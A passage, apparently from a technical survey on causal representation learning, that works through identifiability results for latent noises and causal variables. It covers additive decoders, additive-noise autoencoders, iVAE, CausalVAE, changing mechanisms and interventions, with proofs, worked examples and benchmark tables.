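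They explain the differences with an analogy from mechanics. A conformal map resembles a nearly rigid solid. With three or more sources and equally many observed variables, a conformal map can only shift, rotate, rescale and invert space (inversion turns a sphere inside out). The class of conformal maps is much richer when there are more observed variables than sources. A volume-preserving map resembles an incompressible fluid, which one can stir into almost any arrangement. Even knowing the sources' distribution exactly does not remove this freedom.

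In an SCM with additive noise, the Jacobian of the reduced form is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is always 1 and the reduced form preserves volume. Preserving volume is not enough to identify the noises, and the reduced form is neither orthogonal nor conformal once the graph has an arrow.

### Additive decoders

In a picture of two separate objects, each object contributes its own part of the image. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, turn this into a condition on the decoder. They divide the code into blocks z_B, one for each object, and require

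dec(z) = Σ_B dec_B(z_B)

For two balls that move in a plane, each block holds the two coordinates of one ball.

The proof is easiest to follow with one entry per block. Suppose the true decoder is Σₖ gₖ(zₖ), and a learned code c reconstructs the images perfectly. Each true factor is then some function of the learned code, zₖ = vₖ(c), and the learned decoder equals Σₖ gₖ(vₖ(c)). The learned decoder is additive too, so its mixed second derivative with respect to two different entries cᵢ and cⱼ is zero:

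Σₖ [ gₖ″ · ∂ᵢvₖ · ∂ⱼvₖ + gₖ′ · ∂ᵢ∂ⱼvₖ ] = 0

Here gₖ′ and gₖ″ are vectors with one entry per pixel value. If all these vectors are linearly independent, every coefficient in the sum must be zero, including ∂ᵢvₖ · ∂ⱼvₖ. So at any given point, each true factor varies with at most one entry of the learned code.

Lachapelle and colleagues call the required independence "sufficient nonlinearity". A linear decoder fails this condition because gₖ″ is zero. The condition also requires at least 10 pixel values for two balls with two coordinates each, which any ordinary image provides.

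The result extends from single points to the whole range of z if this range is connected and each block's decoder is invertible. The data then determine the blocks up to their order and an invertible function within each block. The learned code may describe a ball's position in any coordinates, even curved ones, but it cannot mix the positions of the two balls. If each block has only one entry, the data determine z up to permutation and elementwise invertible functions.

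The proof does not assume that the factors are independent, so additive decoders are suitable for causal variables. Suppose the height of one ball influences the height of the other, as in the two-variable model. The image is g₁(S₁) + g₂(S₂), which is additive in the causal variables. In terms of the noises, it is g₁(U₁) + g₂(2U₁ + U₂), which is not additive because the mixed derivative of the second term, 2g₂″, is not zero. An additive decoder therefore recovers S₁ and S₂ instead of the noises.

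We can still use that to find the noises indirectly. Once we have the causal variables up to elementwise functions, and we know the graph, we can compute the conditional percentiles described in the previous section. The elementwise functions aren't a problem, because an increasing function leaves percentiles unchanged and a decreasing one only reverses them. I find this two-stage approach more convincing than using a decoder to separate the noises directly, at least for scenes that fit the additive form.

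Lachapelle and colleagues tested additive decoders on simulated images of two balls, with ten random initializations per setting. To score the codes, they matched the learned blocks to the true ones, then measured rank correlation for a ball's height and the R² of a regression tree for its position in the plane. They multiplied both scores by 100.

| Factors | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
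|---|---|---|
| Two heights, never both in the upper half | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Two positions, drawn independently | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Two positions, dependent | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders reconstructed the images well, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the difference. The additive decoder also did worse when the range of the factors was disconnected, as the theorem suggests it might.

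In the setting with two heights, the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half of the image, though its training data had no such images. Each ball's part of the image depends only on its own variable, so the training data must include each height but not each pair. This weakens the earlier objection to hybrids of causal variables, because an additive decoder can draw the case S = (1, −4) correctly if its training data included both values separately, even though the mechanisms would almost never produce them together.

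The main limitation is occlusion. When one ball hides part of another, the image is no longer a sum of two parts, and Lachapelle and colleagues removed such images from their data. The theory also does not cover a varying number of objects, or objects that look exactly alike. Practical object-based decoders usually use masks to assign each pixel to an object, and these masks break additivity because they depend on all the blocks.

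### Sparse dependence

The compositional decoders of Brady and colleagues are a stricter version of the same idea. Each pixel can respond to only one block at any given point, though the block can change as objects move. Lachapelle and colleagues show that a compositional decoder with continuous second derivatives is always additive, so their guarantee for additive decoders also covers it if it is sufficiently nonlinear. Brady and colleagues have a separate identifiability result that needs only first derivatives.

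Compositional decoders also suit causal variables better than noises. Among the causal variables, a pixel that shows the second ball depends only on S₂, but it depends on both noises, U₁ and U₂, because both affect S₂.

A milder option is to prefer codes whose decoder has many zero derivatives. In the two-variable model with S observed, the true noises give one zero derivative, because S₁ does not depend on U₂. The rotated noises give none, so this preference would exclude them. But the reverse-order solution, where S₂ depends on only one of the two noises, also gives one, so counting zeros would not reveal the direction of the arrow.

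### Additive noise inside the autoencoder

Ong and colleagues restrict the relations between the entries of the code and leave the decoder itself general. Their autoencoder contains a layer that fits an additive noise model to the code:

1. The encoder outputs one value zᵢ for each causal variable. It does not sample, unlike a variational encoder, because random sampling would add its own noise to the estimated noises.
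2. The layer learns an order of the variables and a set of arrows from earlier to later ones, so the graph cannot have cycles.
3. A separate network predicts each zᵢ from its parents. The residual, zᵢ minus the prediction, is the estimated noise.
4. The decoder reconstructs the image from the code and also from a second version of the code that the learned mechanisms generate.

Training minimizes two reconstruction errors, a penalty on arrows, and the distance between the joint distribution of the residuals and that of independent standard normals. Another term pushes the learned order towards a definite choice. The model computes counterfactuals in the usual three steps, using the residuals as the noises.

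Ong and colleagues prove that a code can satisfy this objective without preserving the causal graph's arrows. Their Theorem 1 covers a narrower case, in which the graph is correct and each entry of the code is already an invertible smooth function of one causal variable, zᵢ = ψᵢ(Sᵢ). If Sᵢ has parents and both Sᵢ and zᵢ follow additive noise models, then ψᵢ must be affine.

For one parent the argument runs as follows. Let S₂ = h(S₁) + U₂, and let z₂ = ψ(S₂) = f(S₁) + E, where the residual E is independent of S₁. For any fixed S₁, E moves in one direction as U₂ increases. Its distribution is also the same for every S₁, so by the percentile argument it depends on U₂ alone. (Ong and colleagues infer this from independence directly, but without the fixed direction the inference could fail, as the models with sign changes in the previous section show.) Differentiating with respect to S₁ while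 holding U₂ fixed gives

ψ′(h(S₁) + U₂) · h′(S₁) = f′(S₁)

The right side does not contain U₂, so ψ′ cannot change when U₂ does. It must therefore be constant, which makes ψ affine.

For example, suppose the second entry of the code were S₂³ in the two-variable model. Its variance would be 15 given S₁ = 0 but 303 given S₁ = 1. Because the variance changes with S₁, the residual cannot be independent of S₁, so the additive noise condition rules this entry out. An affine entry such as 3S₂ + 1 satisfies the condition, and its residual is the true noise up to scale and shift. The condition does not rule out nonlinear transformations of a variable without parents, since any invertible function of it is still a valid root.

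The theorem thus removes the elementwise ambiguity for variables with parents, but it assumes that the code has already separated the causal variables. An additive decoder could in principle provide that separation, but the general decoder of Ong and colleagues does not.

Ong and colleagues tested the method on two simulated physical systems, each with two causes and two effects. Pendulum is the set of shadow images described earlier. Flow shows water running out of a container, where the size of a ball and the position of a hole affect the water's height and flow. They added Gaussian noise to each effect, with a standard deviation one tenth of the effect's own, so the data fit the additive noise assumption. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. "Information" is the average mutual information between each true factor and its matched entry. Graph errors are measured by structural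 Hamming distance, and lower is better.

| Model | Pendulum: graph error | Pendulum: information | Flow: graph error | Flow: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive-noise layer | 4.0 | 0.997 | 4.3 | 1.120 |
| CausalVAE without labels | 5.3 | 1.006 | 4.9 | 0.381 |
| CausalVAE with labels | 7.4 | 2.006 | 5.8 | 2.221 |
| FactorVAE | none | 1.210 | none | 0.432 |

CausalVAE is an earlier autoencoder that has a linear causal layer and normally learns from labels. FactorVAE is a variational autoencoder that penalizes dependence. The additive-noise layer had the lowest graph errors on both datasets. Its code was also far more informative than those of the other models trained without labels on Flow, but no more informative on Pendulum. Ong and colleagues attribute the advantage on Flow to the layer's nonlinear mechanisms. Labels doubled the information in CausalVAE's code on Pendulum and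 increased it almost sixfold on Flow.

The graph errors are less impressive than the ranking suggests, since an empty graph would probably do as well on Pendulum, as noted earlier. The method also did only slightly better than an empty graph on structural intervention distance, which counts wrongly predicted effects. It averaged 5.5, and by my count an empty graph would score 6.

Ong and colleagues also used CANDLE, a set of photorealistic images with six factors, such as the object, its size and the background scene. These factors do not cause one another, but they are correlated. For example, large objects do not fit into some indoor scenes. CANDLE therefore tests whether a code separates correlated factors, not whether it finds causal arrows between them. The code had 12 entries to leave room for the sources of the correlation.

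The method scored 0.518 on a measure of how little the factors overlap in the code, compared with 0.429 for CausalVAE without labels and 0.270 for FactorVAE. Ong and colleagues had chosen every model's settings by this same measure, using the true factors. All models did poorly on a measure of whether changing one entry of the code alters only the intended feature of the image. The method scored 0.061, about the same as the 0.062 of a standard variational variant.

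Its best result was an interventional robustness score of 0.800, which measures how stable an entry remains when other factors change. A high score does not guarantee a good code, because an entry that hardly responds to anything is also very stable. In the tests by Leeb and colleagues on the simple MPI3D renderings, a variational autoencoder scored 0.987 on robustness but only 0.046 on DCI disentanglement. On CANDLE, the additive-noise method had a mutual information gap of just 0.017.

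## What do labels, time or changing conditions add?

Datasets often record an extra variable u alongside the observation X, such as the time of each measurement, the laboratory that took it, or a class label. If the distributions of the noises change with u, a correct code must have independent entries under every value of u, and most wrong codes fail this test.

Suppose that both noises of the two-variable model have variance 1 in one condition, and that in another only the variance of U₁ changes, to 4. The rotated noises R₁ and R₂ are independent in the first condition. In the second, each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6, which rules out the rotated code. The change has to affect the two noises differently, because if both variances rose to 4, R₁ and R₂ would stay independent.

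### The variability condition

A theorem by Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, makes this precise. They assume that X = F(U), where F is one-to-one and the same in every condition, and that the noises are independent given u. (The theorem also allows measurement noise on X.) Each noise has a density of the form

p(Uᵢ | u) ∝ Q(Uᵢ) exp( Σⱼ tᵢⱼ(Uᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) )

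The k functions tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, are fixed, and only their weights λᵢⱼ depend on u. For normally distributed noise with mean 0 and a changing variance σ², k = 1, t = U² and λ = −1/(2σ²). If the mean changes too, k = 2 and the statistics are U and U².

Three conditions are enough to follow the proof for two noises with changing variances:

| u | Variances of U₁ and U₂ | λ₁ and λ₂ |
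|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| 1 | 4 and 1 | −0.125 and −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | −0.5 and −0.125 |

The log-density of an observation is

log p(x | u) = log p(U₁ | u) + log p(U₂ | u) + log |det J(x)|

where J is the Jacobian of the map from X back to U. This last term is unknown and may be very complicated, but it does not depend on u. Subtracting the first condition from the other two removes it:

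log p(x | 1) − log p(x | 0) = 0.375U₁² − log 2
log p(x | 2) − log p(x | 0) = 0.375U₂² − log 2

The left sides depend only on the distribution of the data, so any second model of the same kind, with code c, that fits all three conditions must produce the same differences. Therefore U₁² = a·c₁² + b·c₂² + constant, and similarly for U₂². In general, the true statistics are a linear function of the learned ones.

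Non-monotonic statistics such as U² remove the remaining mixing. Suppose a and b were both nonzero. Then the gradient of the right side with respect to c would be zero only at c = (0, 0). But the gradient of U₁² is zero wherever U₁ = 0, which is a whole curve of codes. So a or b must be zero, and U₁ depends on just one entry of the code. Positive and negative values of U₁ also get different codes, because the code has to rebuild X.

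For n noises the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u for which the matrix

L = (λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀))

is invertible. Two noises therefore need three values of u if k = 1 and five if k = 2. In the example the columns of L are (0.375, 0) and (0, 0.375). If the two variances always changed together, the columns would be parallel, and adding more conditions would not help. With a single condition there is nothing to subtract, so the Jacobian term stays and can hide any rotation.

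The data then determine the noises up to permutation and elementwise functions if F is smooth enough and the statistics are either non-monotonic (for k = 1) or twice differentiable (for k ≥ 2). Normal noises are an exception when only their means change. Their statistic is then U itself, which is monotonic, and rotating the noises gives independent normal noises with rotated means in every condition.

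This exception matters for omitted common causes. In the earlier example, T affected both variables, so the noises were U₁ = T + W₁ and U₂ = T + W₂. If the dataset records T, it can serve as u, and the noises are independent given T. But T only shifts their means, by the same amount, so the noises are still not identified.

Time raises a similar problem. The variable u can be a time segment, as in recordings whose variances drift, or the previous observation. Suppose each of two noises equals a fraction of its previous value plus a fresh normal draw with constant variance. Only the noises' means then vary with the previous observation, so the theorem allows a rotation. Also requiring each noise to depend only on its own past would exclude this rotation if the two fractions differ.

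The invertibility condition is also all-or-nothing. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* notes that invertible matrices can differ greatly in numerical stability, and that most identifiability results assume unlimited data. If the variances almost move together, they still satisfy the theorem's condition, but identification may require a very large sample.

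### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem and colleagues build the iVAE by changing the prior of a variational autoencoder. A small network computes a mean and variance for each entry of the code from u, replacing the fixed standard normals. The encoder takes both X and u as input. With unlimited data, maximizing the usual training objective recovers the noises up to the theorem's ambiguity, provided that the encoder can represent the true distribution of codes given X and u and that training reaches the global maximum.

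Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on five simulated sources, mixed by a neural network, over 40 time segments of 1,000 observations each. The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement did not recover the sources well. They also compared the iVAE with time-contrastive learning, the method of classifying observations by condition that Monti and colleagues use. The two performed similarly on most data. But when a single observed variable identified the segment, the classifier predicted the segment without unmixing anything and failed to recover the sources. The iVAE cannot take this shortcut because it has to model the whole distribution of X.

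For an SCM with fixed mechanisms, the sources in this theorem are the noises. They cannot be the causal variables, because S₁ and S₂ remain dependent given u. The theorem supports reading a code as noises much better than independence alone does, but it requires the noise distributions to change while everything else stays the same.

### Labels for the causal variables

In the iVAE, u may carry very little information about an individual image. Stronger supervision labels each image with the values of the causal variables themselves, such as the angle of a pendulum. Several models combine such labels with an explicit noise code and a causal layer.

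Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, arrange the steps as follows:

1. The encoder reads the image and its labels and outputs the noises U, whose prior is a set of independent standard normals.
2. The causal layer solves S = AᵀS + U, which gives S = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹U. The entry of A in row j and column i is the effect of Sⱼ on Sᵢ.
3. A mask layer recomputes each Sᵢ from its parents and its noise, multiplying all other variables by zero. When a user sets a variable to a new value, this layer passes the effect on to its children.
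4. The decoder turns S into an image.

Identification in *CausalVAE* comes from the labels. A second prior centres each causal variable in S on its own label, which fixes what each entry represents, and another training term learns A by predicting each label from the labels of its parents. The two priors are hard to reconcile because the noises U determine S, but only the prior on S depends on the labels, so training has to balance them. The paper's identifiability theorem keeps the causal variables separate but identifies the noises only up to an invertible matrix, which could mix them.

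Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the code depended on the labels, using the maximal information coefficient (0 means no dependence and 100 a perfect relation). On the Pendulum images, CausalVAE scored 95.1, a model with labels but no causal layer scored 93.8, and a version of CausalVAE without labels or the mask layer scored 21.2. On the Flow images, the labelled model without a causal layer scored 75.5, higher than CausalVAE's 72.1. The causal layer is useful for interventions, but these scores give little evidence that it helps to find the variables.

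A different score favours the causal structure more. The model in *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, called ICM-VAE, uses labels and a known graph. It computes each causal variable as

Sᵢ = exp(aᵢ)·Uᵢ + bᵢ

where neural networks compute aᵢ and bᵢ from the parents. The prior on each causal variable depends on its label and its parents, and a theorem extends the iVAE's variability condition to this prior. Its DCI disentanglement score on Pendulum was 0.997, compared with 0.885 for CausalVAE and 0.483 for an iVAE that also had labels. (These are medians over three seeds.) DCI penalizes an entry that carries information about several variables, which a high dependence on the right label does not rule out. This may explain why the benefit of the causal structure is clearer here.

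Every mechanism in ICM-VAE is increasing in its noise, because exp(aᵢ) is positive. So once the model has the right causal variables and graph, the percentile argument for observed causal variables applies, and the noises are identified up to elementwise functions.

*FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, January 2026) also takes the graph as given. It assumes additive noise but models each noise's distribution with a separate flexible network, so the noises need not be normal. Each causal variable may occupy several entries of the code, and a training term requires a linear function of those entries to predict the variable's label. The labels and the fixed graph provide the supervision, but the main paper has no theorem showing that the noises are identifiable.

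Jin and colleagues built a dataset called Filter, in which the factors have distributions with several peaks. On this dataset, FlexCausal had a maximal information coefficient of 98.88, compared with 95.61 for CausalVAE. Without the flexible noise distributions, FlexCausal's score fell to 91.88, below CausalVAE's, so the flexible distributions seem to account for the improvement on data designed to require them.

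DEAR (Shen and colleagues, 2022) puts an SCM in the prior of a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Jin and colleagues describe DEAR as learning the causal structure with supervision. The identifying information has to come from that supervision, because the adversarial loss makes the generated images match the data, and matching the data cannot by itself identify a code.

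Exact labels make the problem much easier. If they give the values of S and the graph is known, we can compute the noises from conditional percentiles without using the images. The autoencoder then mainly learns how the images depend on S. Good scores for autoencoders trained with these labels are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder can discover unlabelled causal variables.

### Changing the mechanisms

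Without labels for S, changing noise distributions leave open which variables the noises drive. The mixing function can absorb an arrow of any fixed strength, an ambiguity that *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* calls transitivity. The paper proposes to break it by letting the strength of the arrows change:

Sᵢ := Σⱼ λⱼᵢ(u)·Sⱼ + Uᵢ

Here λⱼᵢ is the effect of Sⱼ on Sᵢ. The noises are normal, with means and variances that may also depend on u, while the mixing function g stays fixed. If the effect of S₁ on S₂ varies, g cannot absorb the whole effect, because g would have to vary too.

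Even when the coefficient of S₁ in the equation for S₂ changes across conditions, g can still absorb any constant part of it. Suppose the coefficient is 2, 3 and 4 in three conditions. Replacing S₂ with S′₂ = S₂ − 2S₁, and adjusting g in the same way for all three conditions, gives a model with coefficients 0, 1 and 2 that fits equally well. The paper proves that a variable is unidentifiable if the effect of any of its parents has a constant part.

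The paper excludes this by assuming a reference condition in which the effects vanish. A chemical that blocks the interaction between two proteins might create such a condition. The paper also requires at least six suitably different values of u for two variables joined by an arrow. Its main theorem states that the data then determine the causal variables up to permutation, scaling and shifts. The data determine the graph only up to a class of graphs with the same conditional independences, unless the parameters of different mechanisms also change independently.

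Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models*, extend the theorem to nonlinear effects:

Sᵢ := gᵢᵘ(PAᵢ) + Uᵢ

For each variable, the derivatives of gᵢᵘ with respect to all its parents must now be zero at some value of u, which may differ between variables. If this condition fails for one variable, that variable is unidentifiable, but according to the theorem its children may still be identifiable. If each variable is also distorted by an invertible function, the guarantee weakens to identifiability up to elementwise functions.

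The positive half of these theorems has a gap, which the two-variable model can show. Let the coefficient be 0 in the reference condition and 2 in another, with noise variances of 1 in both. Now rotate the causal variables:

S′₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2
S′₂ = (S₂ − S₁)/√2

In the reference condition, S′₁ and S′₂ are independent standard normals, so S′₁ has no effect on S′₂, as required. In the other condition, their variances are 5 and 1 and their covariance is 2, so they follow the model S′₂ := 0.4S′₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 0.2. With a suitably adjusted g, this rotated model generates the same data as the true one, even though each rotated variable mixes both true variables. More conditions of the same general kind do not help, because any joint normal distribution of S′₁ and S′₂ fits a linear model with some coefficient, means and noise variances.

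The proofs first identify the noises with nonlinear ICA and then use them to find the causal variables. But the iVAE's theorem requires a fixed map from noises to observations, and here that map changes with the coefficients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their extension must keep u from compromising the identifiability of the noises. The rotated example is linear and normal, so it also belongs to their class of models. A second reference condition would exclude it if the noise variances had changed by different factors, because S′₁ and S′₂ would be correlated in that condition.

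In simulations that matched the assumptions about the noise, the weight-variant method reached a mean correlation of 0.95 with the true causal variables. With uniform, Laplace or gamma noises the score was 0.82 or 0.83. However, the simulated coefficients were between 0.1 and 2, so no effect ever vanished, and the experiments switched off the penalty that enforces the reference condition. Something else, perhaps the network or its initialization, must have favoured the true variables, and correlation between the variables can also inflate this score. (The paper that introduced the method also applies it to brain scans.)

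### Exchangeable mechanisms

The results so far rely on changes in different parts of the model. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms* puts them in a common framework with three kinds of variables: exogenous sources (the noises U), causal variables S and observations X. The framework describes changing conditions using exchangeable data, whose joint distribution does not depend on the order of the data points.

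By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as one generated by drawing a parameter θ and then drawing every observation independently given θ. For example, θ could be the variance of U₁ in a hospital, drawn anew for each hospital. If θ always has the same value, the data are independent draws from one distribution, which is the case where nonlinear ICA fails. The framework gives the noises, the mechanisms and the mixing function separate parameters, so one can ask which of them must vary.

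| Result | What varies | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal direction, with two observed causal variables | the distribution of the cause, or the mechanism of the effect | the graph |
| Time-contrastive learning | the distributions of the sources | exogenous sources |
| Its dual version | a separate transformation of each source before a fixed mixing | exogenous sources |
| Causal component analysis, with a known graph | the mechanism of each causal variable | causal variables |
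| Latent neural causal models | the distributions of the sources and the mechanisms | exogenous sources, causal variables and the graph |
| Combined theorem | each causal variable's mechanism, through interventions on single variables | exogenous sources, causal variables and the graph |

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* proves that variation in either the cause or the mechanism is enough to identify the causal direction between two variables, assuming that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. For instance, if only the variance of U₁ changes, P(S₂ | S₁) stays the same, but P(S₂) and P(S₁ | S₂) both change. Earlier work on exchangeable data assumed that both the cause and the mechanism vary.

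The dual version of time-contrastive learning treats changes in the noise distribution as changes in the mixing function. For example, a normal noise whose standard deviation doubles has the same effect on X as a fixed noise that the mixing function first multiplies by 2. In a medical study, the first description would suit patients with different conditions, and the second would suit several diagnostic methods applied to one patient. But the result covers only methods that transform each source separately before the fixed mixing, not methods that mix the sources differently.

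The result for latent neural causal models restates earlier work that also uses a condition in which the parents' effects vanish. It therefore has the same problem with rotated variables, and the claim that it identifies everything at once needs the same caution.

The combined theorem needs fewer conditions because it uses each one twice, as a change in the sources and as a change in a mechanism. For n causal variables, it requires n + 1 interventions instead of 2n + 1. Each source must have a density with a single sufficient statistic, and intervening on each source must change the corresponding mechanism almost everywhere.

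## What do interventions identify?

An experiment changes the data distribution on purpose, whereas in the previous section the extra information was often just a label on data whose distribution happened to change. For example, a laboratory might measure gene expression in one batch of untreated cells and in several other batches, each with a different gene program suppressed. This produces one dataset per intervention. If no cell appears in two batches, the learner can compare only distributions, whereas before-and-after pairs would also let it compare individual cases. The learner may also not know which latent variable each intervention targeted, but the theorems below assume that the mixing function g is the same in every dataset.

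### What one intervention changes

The causal factorization turns the log-density of an observation into a sum with one term per mechanism:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(Sᵢ | PAᵢ) + log |det J(x)|

where J is the Jacobian of the map from X back to S. An intervention on one variable replaces one term of the sum. If we subtract the log-densities of two datasets, the other mechanisms cancel, and so does the unknown Jacobian term. The remainder depends only on the target and its parents.

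*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2025) uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-density. The difference between the scores of two datasets has one entry per latent variable. When only one dataset comes from an intervention, every entry is zero except those for the target and its parents. When both come from perfect interventions on the same target, only the target's entry can be nonzero, because neither new mechanism depends on the parents.

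In the two-variable model, the intervention S₂ := V, with V standard normal, replaces the term −(S₂ − 2S₁)²/2 in the log-density with −S₂²/2. The log-density therefore changes by 2S₁² − 2S₁S₂ plus a constant, and the gradient of this change is (4S₁ − 2S₂, −2S₁). The table shows this comparison and three others, for a code of causal variables and for the original noise code (S₁, S₂ − 2S₁).

| Datasets compared | Difference for the causal variables | Difference for the noises |
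|---|---|---|
| Variance of U₁ raised to 4, against the original | (0.75S₁, 0) | (0.75U₁, 0) |
| Variance of U₂ raised to 4, against the original | (−1.5U₂, 0.75U₂) | (0, 0.75U₂) |
| S₂ := V, against the original | (4S₁ − 2S₂, −2S₁) | (−2S₂, −2S₁) |
| S₂ := 2V, against S₂ := V | (0, 0.75S₂) | (1.5S₂, 0.75S₂) |

Changing only the noise of S₂ affects one entry of the noise code but both causal variables. With two perfect interventions on S₂, both entries of the noise code change but only one causal variable does. So a learner that looks for the code with the fewest changes will find the noises from the first kind of experiment and the causal variables from the second.

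The learner can run this search without knowing S. Multiplying the score difference of X by the transposed Jacobian of a candidate decoder gives the score difference in terms of that decoder's code. For example, a code that rotates the causal variables by 45 degrees turns the first row of the table into (0.53S₁, −0.53S₁). This row has no zero entries, so the learner can reject the code. The learner can estimate the score difference of X by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The log-odds of an ideal classifier equal the difference in log-density up to a constant, so their gradient is the score difference.

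Some questions can be answered without a latent code. Varıcı and colleagues point out that the score differences of two interventions with different targets add up to the score difference of both interventions together. Therefore, if two drugs each act on a single, different latent variable, we can simulate their untried combination using only the scores of X.

### The proof for two perfect interventions per variable

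Suppose perfect interventions on Sᵢ produce two datasets, in which Sᵢ has densities q and q̃. Let c be another code that reconstructs the data perfectly, so that S = v(c) for some smooth invertible function v. This code has its own causal model, in which both datasets must also come from perfect interventions on one entry, say cₖ.

1. Subtract the two log-densities of X. In the true model, everything cancels except r(Sᵢ) = log q̃(Sᵢ) − log q(Sᵢ).
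2. Do the same in the other model. The result is a function of cₖ alone, which we call ρ(cₖ).
3. Both models fit the data, so r(vᵢ(c)) = ρ(cₖ) for every c.
4. Differentiate with respect to any other entry cₗ. The right side does not contain cₗ, so r′(Sᵢ) · ∂vᵢ/∂cₗ = 0.
5. If r′ is nonzero almost everywhere, ∂vᵢ/∂cₗ must be zero almost everywhere, and by continuity it is zero everywhere. Sᵢ is therefore a function of cₖ alone.

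If every variable has such a pair of datasets, the argument applies to each variable. Since v is invertible, no two variables can depend on the same single entry. The code therefore contains the causal variables up to permutation and elementwise functions.

We find the graph by comparing each intervention with the original data. In the third row of the table both entries change, so S₁ is a parent of S₂. In the first row only the target's entry changes, so S₁ has no parents. Von Kügelgen and colleagues identify the graph without the original data, but they must assume faithfulness, meaning that the variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies. The earlier example in which a direct effect of −6 cancels an indirect effect of 6 violates this assumption.

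Step 5 requires the two interventions to differ enough. Two different normal distributions for Sᵢ always satisfy the condition on r′. If q and q̃ agree over a range of values, r′ is zero there. If this happens for two variables, a wrong code can mix the two variables within those ranges.

No set of interventions can remove the elementwise functions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any intervention on the true variables corresponds to an equally sparse intervention on the transformed ones, with the same effect on X. So we cannot read the size of an effect in physical units from the code. Some measures of an effect's strength do not depend on the elementwise functions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the one we get by cutting an arrow and feeding the effect an independent copy of its cause. For the arrow from S₁ to S₂, this divergence is log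 √5, about 0.80.

### One perfect intervention per variable

With the original data and only one perfect intervention on each variable, the proof has to allow for models that confuse the targets. Suppose a wrong model has a variable c₁ without parents and attributes the intervention on S₂ to c₁ and the one on S₁ to c₂. The ratio between the new and old densities of S₂,

b = p̃(S₂) / p(S₂ | S₁)

must then be a function of c₁ alone. According to the wrong model, the intervention on S₁ affects only c₂ and leaves the distribution of c₁ unchanged. So b must have the same distribution in the original data as in the data with S₁ changed.

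That would be a strange coincidence, and von Kügelgen and colleagues rule it out in their two-variable theorem by assuming a genericity condition. In the two-variable model with S₂ := V, log b is 2S₁² − 2S₁S₂. Its mean is −2 in the original data and −8 after the variance of U₁ rises to 4, so the data rule out the confused model. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for more variables, but with n variables there are n! − 1 ways to confuse the targets.

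The same theorem requires b to change with S₂ at every point. A linear model with normal noises and an arrow always violates this somewhere (here at S₁ = 0), so the theorem does not strictly cover the linear normal models in the simulations that accompany it. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, prove identifiability for those models with any number of variables. In these models, the change in log-density is always a quadratic function of S, as in the example 2S₁² − 2S₁S₂. They use this to show that any two codes that fit all the datasets are related by an invertible linear map. Perfect interventions then reduce the ambiguity to permutation and rescaling. The data also determine the number of latent variables, which von Kügelgen and colleagues assume is known.

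If the mixing function is linear, the latent model can be arbitrary. The algorithm of Varıcı and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each intervention, collect the score differences of X at many points. They lie in a subspace with one dimension for the target and at most one for each parent.
2. Choose any direction in this subspace and project X onto it. This gives a code entry that mixes the target with its parents.
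3. Compute the score differences of the code to find which entries are upstream of which.
4. For perfect interventions, take the dataset in which a variable was the target, regress its entry on the upstream entries, and subtract the prediction.

Suppose step 2 returns S₁ and S₂ + 3S₁. In the dataset with S₂ := V, S₁ and S₂ are independent, so regressing the second component on the first gives a slope of 3, and subtracting the prediction leaves S₂. In the original data, the same regression gives a slope of 5 and leaves U₂. The learner can obtain either the causal variable or its noise from the same code, depending on which dataset it uses for the last step.

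The next table lists the main theorems, including one from *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) that allows several variables to change at once. "Exact" means up to permutation and elementwise functions. In the rows with a linear mixing function or a linear latent model, these functions reduce to rescaling. A surrounding parent of a variable is a parent that also has an arrow to each of the variable's children.

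| Source | Latent model | Mixing | Data | Variables | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | two variables, general | general | original data and one perfect intervention per variable, with genericity | exact | full |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | general | general | two perfect interventions per variable, known to share a target | exact | full |
| Varıcı and colleagues | general | general | original data and two perfect interventions per variable, pairing unknown | exact | full |
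| Varıcı and colleagues | general | linear | original data and one perfect intervention per variable | exact | full |
| Varıcı and colleagues | general | linear | original data and one imperfect intervention per variable | mixed with parents | ancestors only |
| Varıcı and colleagues | sufficiently nonlinear | linear | original data and one imperfect intervention per variable | mixed with surrounding parents | full |
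| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, normal noises | general | original data and one perfect intervention per variable | exact | full |
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, normal noises | general | original data and one imperfect intervention per variable, none on the noise alone | not identified | ancestors only |
| Ng and colleagues | nonlinear, additive normal noises | general | many datasets with varied mechanisms | mixed with surrounding parents | full |

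"General" mixing still means smooth and invertible. Most rows also need conditions on how strongly the interventions change the mechanisms.

Because the variables are hidden, it matters in practice whether the learner must know which datasets share a target. Ng and colleagues show that for single-target interventions, knowing this pairing is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to relabelling. Varıcı and colleagues remove this requirement by searching over pairings and encoders together. They prove that no wrong pairing can satisfy all their constraints, provided that the original data are available and each new mechanism differs sufficiently from the original one.

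### When the graph is known

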